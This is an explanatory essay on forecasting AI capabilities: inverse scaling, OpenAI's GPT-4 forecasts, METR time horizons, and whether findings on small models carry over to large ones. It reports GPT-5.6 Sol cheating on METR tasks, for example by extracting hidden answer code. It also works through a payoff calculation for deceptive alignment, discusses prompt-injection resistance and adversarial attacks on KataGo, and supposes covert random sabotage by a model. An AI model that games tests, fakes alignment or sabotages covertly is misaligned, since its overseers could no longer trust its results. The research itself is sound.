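One of the contest's tasks suggests how a fall and a recovery could both come from steady improvement. It took ordinary questions and inserted the word "not", which reversed the answers. Suppose there are two options, *k* is the chance that a model knows the answer to the original question, and *n* is the chance that it takes "not" into account. If these are independent, its chance of being right is

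kn + (1 − k)(1 − n)

because a model that misses the "not" is right only when it was wrong about the original question. With invented values, the score falls and then recovers:

| Model | Knows the original answer (*k*) | Notices "not" (*n*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Large | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Very large | 95% | 95% | 91% |

Neither skill gets worse as models grow. A researcher who had only the small and medium models would predict that scores would keep falling, but one who tested the two skills separately could see that larger models' scores would depend on when models started to notice the "not".

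Recovery isn't guaranteed, and scores that improve with scale can later get worse. In one of the winning tasks, models were told to ignore any instructions in the text that followed, which contained one. Models got better at this as they grew, then got worse. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected larger ones to be better at resisting instructions hidden in a document.

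### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most successful of these extrapolations. The company fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to small runs trained with the same methods as GPT-4. *C* is the amount of training computation, *c* is the loss that would remain however large *C* became, and *b* is negative, so the loss falls as *C* grows. (These constants are not the ones in Hoffmann's formula.) None of the runs used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction soon after training began, without using any results from the run itself, and measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

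OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate, the share of its attempts that produce a working program, on problems from the coding benchmark HumanEval. It averaged the natural logarithm of the pass rate across problems and found that the negative of this average shrank as a power of the training computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical pass rate is 9% at one hundred-thousandth of the planned computation and 30% at one thousandth. The negative logarithms are about 2.4 and 1.2, so multiplying the computation by 100 halves the negative logarithm. Multiplying it by another 1,000, to reach the planned amount, would divide the negative logarithm by about 2.8, to about 0.43, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 65%.

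Before making its forecasts, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that its forecasts for most of the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted, even though one might expect the problems that small models already handle well to be the safest to forecast.

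The 15 problems are an important omission. OpenAI says it can't reliably estimate very low pass rates, so it limited the method to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore covers improvement only on problems the small models could already solve occasionally. It doesn't predict whether a larger model will solve problems that its predecessors never did, and those are the most likely to produce a surprise.

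Several conditions made prediction easier for OpenAI. It had designed its training system to behave predictably at different scales, and it used the same methods for the small runs and the large one. It also predicted averages over many tokens or attempts, which smooths out erratic results on individual problems. An outsider trying to predict a competitor's next model would have none of these advantages, and would usually not know how much computation the competitor had used. OpenAI also chose which forecasts to publish, so its report can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

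The report names the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks as examples of abilities that remain hard to predict, and gives results for one of them, Hindsight Neglect. In this task, the model has to decide whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. Suppose a person had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and won. Taking the bet was still a mistake, because its average result is a loss of $85. But in all the solved examples in the prompt, good bets had won and bad ones had lost, so a model could learn to judge a bet by its result. OpenAI's earlier models became less accurate at this task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

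## Measuring progress by how long a task takes a person

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and a score of 60% shows little about how hard the questions were. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The best models' horizons grew from under four minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026, and the trend still held in November. But METR had begun to run short of tasks long enough to test the models, and models do much worse at the daily work of AI companies than their horizons suggest.

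### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring progress by how long a task takes a person in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's post of the same title (2025) explains why task length seemed a good guide to difficulty. AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through many steps on their own, often seemed to have the skills for each step but failed to carry out enough steps in a row.

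The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays people to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

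A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from eight to 16. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and *k* = 1, a model has an 80% chance at a three-hour task and a 20% chance at a 48-hour one.

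The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long a model works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Repetition doesn't make a task longer, since METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a great deal. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

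### Whose hours count

Task times need to come from trained people, because someone who can't program won't debug a complex system however long they spend on it. METR times professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They know the field but not the particular project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. It thinks its times probably overestimate how long the work would take someone who does it every day.

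The overestimate could be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the exact field may be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. If experts needed a tenth of the time for every task, a 12-hour horizon would become 72 minutes. The doubling time would stay the same, because dividing every horizon by ten doesn't change the ratios between them.

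The doubling time would change if expertise saved a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones. This seems likely, since knowing a project well saves a person from many wrong turns. Suppose experts take half as long as METR's professionals on a one-hour task and a tenth as long on a 16-hour one. If a model's horizon grows from one hour to 16 on METR's scale, it has doubled four times. In experts' time, it has grown from 30 minutes to 96, or only about 1.7 doublings.

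### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from an enlarged set of tasks. The first five rows below come from its table, and the last two are later results reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
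| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | |

METR's January table also gives three doubling times for the best models' horizon: about 196 days with data from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Growth may really have sped up, but a shorter series also has fewer models, so a couple of unusual results can shift the estimate. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate and no range for the 89-day one.

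The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, also removing some and correcting others, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the models were the same in both calculations, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

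### One more year

To project the trend, start with Opus 4.6's 12 hours and let the horizon keep doubling every *T* days. After a year it would be

12 × 2^(365/T) hours.

| Data from | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 209 hours | 3,626 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 83 hours | 574 hours |
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 43 hours | 158 hours |

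The forecasts for one year ahead range from about one 40-hour week to more than five. After two years, the highest forecast is 23 times the lowest and amounts to nearly two years of full-time work. All three rates come from the same January table, so the forecasts differ only in the starting point chosen for the trend line.

The calculation is only illustrative, because it mixes figures from before and after METR corrected its method in March 2026. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and the correction reduced that to 12. The doubling times predate the correction. If it lowered the estimates for recent models more than those for older ones, the true doubling times are somewhat longer than those in the table.

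In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided a partial check by updating METR's series. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

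Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. Over 210 days, 12 hours would grow to about 62, 37 or 25 hours at the three rates. A 40-hour week is closest to 37 hours, which favours the 131-day rate. This evidence is weak because the update used different tasks and "about a week" is too vague to distinguish 37 hours from 50.

### Running out of long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January collection take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those, and the other 26 times are estimates. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described the collection as "now nearly saturated". METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, a warning that applies to Mythos Preview and any more capable model.

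As with Astra's immediate answers, when a model passes nearly every task, its 50% point depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. In a March note, METR (2026) adds that the shape depends heavily on how the model does on very easy tasks. A few careless failures on these short tasks make the curve shallower, which can raise the 50% horizon and make the model look better at long tasks.

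According to the note, reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The particular mix of tasks often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. When METR leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, most models' results hardly change, but Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, from 12 hours to about seven. The drop is due to Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks.

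OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then made the scoring itself a problem. When METR (2026) tested it in June, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tried with the same standard set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

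| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. This is close to a failure of the measure brought on by more capable models. The choice of how to score cheating matters little while models rarely find a way to cheat, but here it changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

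METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably sensible, but it meant METR used the trend to help interpret a measurement that would otherwise have tested the trend.

### Half the time or four times in five

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. In the formula above, success reaches 80% when (t/h)^k is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is

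h / 4^(1/k).

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *k* is 1, and about an eighth if *k* is 0.66. Naam's version of METR's chart gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

Some of this gap may come from the choice of fitted curve. METR's March note finds that reasonable alternatives would raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. If both of the largest changes applied to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours, the horizons would become 7.8 and 6 hours, and the gap would shrink from 9 hours to 1.8.

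METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher standards of reliability. It doesn't report a 99% horizon. With *k* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of only seven minutes, and METR would need many more very short tasks to measure that. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result, because a 99% standard allows only one failure in a hundred.

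### Real work inside AI companies

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a professional's full day of work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. According to another note on METR's site, the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' repairs that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software.

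OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at tasks from the company's own research work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates are still well below what would be expected with a 50% horizon of 16 hours or a week. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

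METR's curve can turn these percentages into rough horizons. Take the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. On the curve, the odds of success equal (h/t)^k. In October the odds were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for the longer ones. Doubling the length therefore divided the odds by 1.58, which makes *k* about 0.66. In March it halved them, so *k* was about 1. Solving for the horizons gives:

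| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values are far below the lengths that OpenAI reported. Still, the table suggests why people disagree about the same company's progress. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely changed, because the curve became flatter as the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

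Naam concentrates on the 80% figure, which he also puts at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting its data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and argues that the gap is widening. This is a strong argument against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary research. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because researchers choose what to give an agent and may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold down the success rate at every task length.

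### Will the trend continue?

People have used METR's chart to predict the abilities of future models as well as to describe past ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR favors an exponential trend because it fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity by a certain date. METR has not adopted an S-shaped trend, which would level off, because it sees no sign of slowing. But METR acknowledges that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and that small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The good fit therefore can't rule out a ceiling. As with the scaling laws for a model's loss, predicting how long the trend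 will continue requires asking what has been driving it.

One possible cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that capabilities in other areas may not have accelerated as much. Software can also check METR's original tasks. If developers' training methods work best on tasks like these, the horizon will rise faster than ability at work that is harder to score.

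Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. A trend that depends on ever larger budgets should slow when budgets stop growing.

AI could also speed up its own development, so even the 89-day doubling time might be too long. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded in November that the company's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives their range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the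 development of better ones.) Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from spending.

The November update to METR's series tested some of the judgement that such research requires. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Because these ratings aren't lengths of time, they can't go on the same chart. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

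## When findings about small systems carry over to large ones

Findings about small AI systems have often held for much larger ones, even when the larger systems had abilities the small ones lacked. Findings seem to carry over when their cause is still present, but researchers often don't know the cause. Some people therefore trust the trends in today's systems until something disrupts them. Others reason from what an extremely capable system could do, and think we can learn very little about it from today's models. Experiments on a superhuman Go program and on models that reason at length are partial evidence against both views.

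### More is different

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a new kind of behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied the idea to AI in a 2022 series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*. He thinks growth in scale has already caused qualitative changes in machine learning several times and will do so again.

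One of his examples is the price of storage. A gigabyte cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990. The idea of translating languages statistically dates from 1949, but IBM published its first such system only in 1988. It learned from 2.87 million sentences, which would have been hard to store much earlier.

Another example is "grokking", which researchers described in 2021. After 1,000 training steps on certain logic and arithmetic problems, a neural network got every training example right but almost no new ones. After about 100,000 steps its score on new examples suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. Anyone who stopped at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

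Steinhardt dated four such changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that trends would break more and more often. Four dates can't support that inference. The gaps between them shrank from 20 years to five to one, and if they had kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many changes would have followed within months. He acknowledged that his list probably favoured recent examples, but offered to bet that more changes would come.

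His physics example is more useful. *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, another post in the series, describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that Enrico Fermi built in Chicago. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but with 57 and nobody controlling it, it would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby.

This jump comes from a smooth change in *k*, the average number of other atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. A million splits lead to 1,000,000 × *k*ⁿ splits *n* rounds later. After 1,000 rounds, that is about 43 if *k* is 0.99 and about 21 billion if *k* is 1.01. Fermi understood the theory and monitored the pile as it grew, so he knew which layer would start the reaction, and he had cadmium rods to control it. Someone who only checked whether the pile was reacting would have had 56 observations suggesting that it was safe. Steinhardt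 thinks AI researchers lack a comparable theory and comparable measurements but could develop both.

### Three imperfect guides

Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, compares three guides to future systems. Current systems are the obvious guide, but they lack abilities that future systems will have. Comparisons with humans suggest what some of those abilities might be, such as using tools, learning a subject from one reading of a textbook and following a plan for months. But these comparisons are persuasive even when they are wrong, and Steinhardt thinks their record in AI is mixed at best. The third guide is the thought experiment, which can treat the system as a perfect optimiser that always chooses the action that best serves its goal. This approach reveals dangers that the other guides miss, but it ignores most of what researchers know about neural networks.

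*Anchor Weights for ML* gives each guide to future AI a rough weight: 4 for current systems, 3 for complex systems such as brains and ecosystems, 2 for thought experiments and 0.3 for humans. Including five minor guides, the weights add up to 10.7, so humans get less than 3% of the total. The weights favor broad classes of examples, and humans are a single example.

One reader objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, since future systems will resemble people in some respects and not in others. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to comparisons with untrained people. If a prompt confuses a colleague, that is good evidence that it leaves something out, but a colleague's trouble with a chess puzzle is weak evidence about whether a model can solve it.

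Steinhardt's main thought experiment concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training so that it can do something else afterwards. Suppose a model has a goal of its own. It gains 1 point in each round when it pursues that goal, and 0.2 points when it does what the developers reward. Training lasts 100 rounds, and people then use the model for 1,000 more. If it pursues its own goal from the start and training corrects it after ten rounds, it gets

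10 × 1 + 1,090 × 0.2 = 228 points.

If it does what the developers reward until training ends, training has no reason to change it, and it gets

100 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 1 = 1,020 points.

A model that cared only about the current round would take the immediate point, and training would correct that behavior. The deception therefore requires a model that can plan ahead and understand that it is in training, so it would not appear in tests on models without those abilities.

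Steinhardt at first found this implausible because the models of the time were bad at both. He dropped that objection because both abilities are useful for many tasks, so training on varied data is likely to produce them. He still doubts the details. It isn't clear why a model would acquire such a goal, it would probably learn what its developers reward before it could make long plans, and complex stories about the future are almost always wrong. He thinks models are more likely to have something like human drives, such as curiosity, which could cause similar problems without a single goal to maximise.

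### From viruses to people

Steinhardt nevertheless believes that researchers can learn a lot about future systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones. His first case is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. Researchers discovered them in 2013. Neural networks have since gained pretraining and the ability to learn from a handful of examples, but as far as he knew in 2022, every one was still vulnerable. The main remedy, training the model on adversarial inputs, was also the same everywhere, and it helps only partly.

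He makes a similar case about data. From around 2016, researchers found that pretrained networks needed fewer labelled examples to learn a task, and that more and better pretraining data reduced the number further. If that trend continued, models would eventually learn a task from very few examples, as GPT-3 did.

His third example is a prediction about what networks do when their training doesn't determine the right behaviour. He put them at about 8 on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 10 (exactly what the developers intended). A model trained only on pictures from the United States might ignore the words on a French street sign or mistake it for a similar American one, but it wouldn't do something arbitrary. If there are only a few plausible ways to generalise, fairly weak hints should be enough to select the right one. He hoped this would help developers get models to do what people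 want instead of fooling them.

Because machine learning is young, he also looked to biology. The phage group, which helped found molecular biology, studied viruses that attack bacteria, though some biologists doubted that anything so simple could teach them about complex organisms. The group discovered restriction enzymes, which cut DNA and became the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod later worked out how genes are regulated by studying the bacterium *E. coli*. Most of the essential findings held for humans, even though a human has 30 trillion cells and a bacterium has one.

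Steinhardt concludes that a finding carries over because of some mechanism, though the mechanism is often obvious only in hindsight. Restriction enzymes illustrate this better than he says. Bacteria make these enzymes, and that finding doesn't carry over to human cells. But the enzymes also cut human DNA, because it is the same kind of molecule as bacterial DNA.

One reader replied that the virus researchers already knew a good deal about the organisms they hoped to explain. If aliens with a very different biology studied *E. coli* to predict what Earth's intelligent inhabitants were like, they might conclude that people reproduce by dividing in two and sense the world mainly through chemicals. The reader thinks AI researchers are in the aliens' position.

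Biologists could discard any finding that didn't fit people, which is a good reason not to rely on biology's successes. The aliens would do best to ask why each finding was true. A bacterium can reproduce by dividing in two because it has only one cell, so they would have little reason to expect a large animal to reproduce that way. The finding that bacteria copy information to pass on their traits would be safer to extend, because every organism that passes on its traits must copy information somehow.

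### How the 2022 predictions have fared

Steinhardt attached few dates or probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can score them strictly. His prediction about adversarial inputs has held up well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that image classifiers, language models and Go programs all still fail badly on such inputs.

Models now routinely use tools, one of the abilities he expected from the comparison with humans. Another was making plans that take months, but METR's trend has only reached tasks of about a working week. He also expected models to become aware of their surroundings, and they can now tell many tests from real use, which is part of that awareness.

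The evidence for his view that weak hints would be enough is mixed. Training GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model worked well for language tasks, but not for predicting which answers people prefer, which is closer to the problem he hoped hints would solve.

Some trends have broken, as Astra's immediate answers show, and others have lasted, including the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss. Both outcomes are consistent with his series, which makes it hard to refute as a whole. But he did propose one clear test, which is whether researchers would find, by 2027, important regularities in machine learning that survive repeated qualitative changes.

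### Evidence from the wrong kind of system

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 online essay, presents the strongest case against relying on current models. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with human-like ability in all kinds of mental work.) The traditional fears are about systems that can model the world, plan privately and act to get what they want. People are the main known examples of such systems, and the essay argues that language models don't work this way. It compares using language models to predict AGI with using the computer-controlled opponents in video games from around 2000 to predict language models. If the essay is right, evidence that language models don't plot against anyone shows only that they aren't the systems people feared.

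The essay also describes how researchers could correctly conclude that a kind of model is safe because of something it can't do, then go on believing it is safe after they change the design to remove that limitation and make the model more useful. The looped design reported for Astra could lead to this mistake, because safety researchers had relied on models having to write down long chains of reasoning.

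One commenter thought the essay overstated its case, because models might automate research while still being unable to plan without writing, in which case people could read their plans. The commenter put the probability of this at around 15%, though the recent growth in what models can do without written reasoning has probably lowered it. The commenter also argued that researchers could learn more from carefully designed experiments than from watching how ordinary chatbots behave. The essay's writer replied that the title might not be accurate and restated the main claim more narrowly, saying that the limits of today's models are not necessarily the limits of an AGI.

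The narrower claim seems right, but the broader one depends on a clear boundary between language models and some later kind of system. Development since 2023 has made that boundary harder to find. According to the essay, developers would reach the limits of language models and move on to another approach. Instead, they have kept adding reinforcement learning, long written reasoning, tools and perhaps loops to language models, and it is unclear which addition would make the earlier evidence irrelevant.

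Quintin Pope takes the opposite view in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. According to a reader's summary, he points out that improvements in ability have usually worked well with existing methods for making models behave, and he expects this to continue. That argument is itself a rule of thumb based on past success, so it can't settle whether such rules will last.

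### Arguments about the limit

The alternative is to reason about systems at the limit of ability, but such arguments are hard to test. In a later dispute, one commenter defended the theory that powerful AI systems will seek power by saying that it makes few useful predictions about today's models, which aren't powerful. This may be true, but it would also mean that no evidence from today's models could count against the theory. The argument does badly by Vitalik Buterin's standard of galaxy brain resistance, because people could use the same defence for almost any conclusion about future AI.

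Detailed stories about the limit also depend on many assumptions. If a story needs six independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole story is about 26% likely (0.8⁶). Steinhardt therefore expects something roughly like deceptive alignment, but with many details different. A vaguer prediction is more likely to be true, but it gives researchers less idea of what to look for. He also warns that emergence alone isn't reason enough to predict a particular ability.

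Another reader of the series asked whether philosophical reasoning had ever predicted anything better than data, and noted that Steinhardt's examples of sudden change all came from data. Steinhardt replied that each approach had its strengths. He credits reasoning about optimisers with the insight that models trained to produce probable text will repeat common falsehoods, because that training does not reward truthfulness. But he made this point after researchers had measured the effect.

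Thought experiments are most useful when they lead to a measurement. Deceptive alignment, for example, requires a model that can recognise when it is being trained or tested. Researchers can now measure how well models recognise tests, whether or not deceptive alignment ever occurs.

### A superhuman Go program and a simple trick

Go allows a fairer test than most subjects because programs already play it far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which had learned by playing itself. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

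The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this version lost all 1,000 games.

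They then trained another opponent, which found a more effective strategy: getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This opponent loses to human amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing Go well.

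People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the opponent's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developers began training it on positions like these. Tseng and colleagues tested the improved versions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other.

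| Version of KataGo | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | Ring | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Modified ring | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023, more of this training | Modified ring | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023, more of this training | New trick with gifts of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| May 2024, further positions added | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
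| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final attacker | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits |

The defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had already encountered, but not against new variations, which look much the same to a person. The newly trained attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the defender's computation. Tseng and colleagues also replaced the type of neural network in KataGo, in case its design caused the weakness, but ring attacks still beat the new version. They suspect that a program that only plays itself may never learn to judge such positions.

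These results support Steinhardt's prediction, since a weakness first found in image classifiers also appeared in a program far beyond human ability. Comparing the program with people would have led to the wrong prediction, because we would expect a person who beats every professional to avoid a mistake that a beginner can learn to avoid in minutes.

The Go program KataGo illustrates a problem with one kind of argument about behaviour in the limit. Theorists have proved that an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The proof holds, but KataGo had not reached that ideal, and its superhuman results did not show how far it fell short.

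The ring attack succeeded less often when KataGo searched more, so greater ability did help a little. Wang and colleagues thought much more training on adversarial positions might eventually make attacks too computationally demanding. They also cautioned that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

### Do more capable models fail more consistently?

A perfect optimiser with the wrong goal would pursue it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' mistakes become more consistent as the models improve. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

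error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes between attempts. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On every task, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

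The effect of size was less clear. On easy exam questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were somewhat less consistent, though the trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew, so the models learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. In their summary for a general audience, the researchers call the relationship with intelligence inconsistent and the effect of long tasks their most robust finding.

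Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, so incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 75%. Averaging 32 answers lowers the variance to about 0.009 and the incoherence to about 9%. But a model acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

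There is a problem with using this measure to compare weaker and stronger models. Suppose a model fails a certain pass-or-fail test with probability *p*. Its squared bias is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to *p*, so its incoherence is 1 − *p*:

| Chance of failing | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
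| 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

From the first row to the last, the model becomes much better and its variance ends up the same, but its incoherence quadruples. Part of the increase on hard questions could therefore come from models that used to fail nearly every time and now sometimes succeed. The researchers used a logarithmic measure for their main results on exam questions but found similar patterns with squared error. They also say that incoherence describes the make-up of the errors, not their number, and can rise while the total error falls.

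The measure also can't distinguish accidental failures from deliberate ones. A model that deliberately sabotaged 5% of its tasks, chosen at random to avoid suspicion, would have an incoherence of 95% by this formula.

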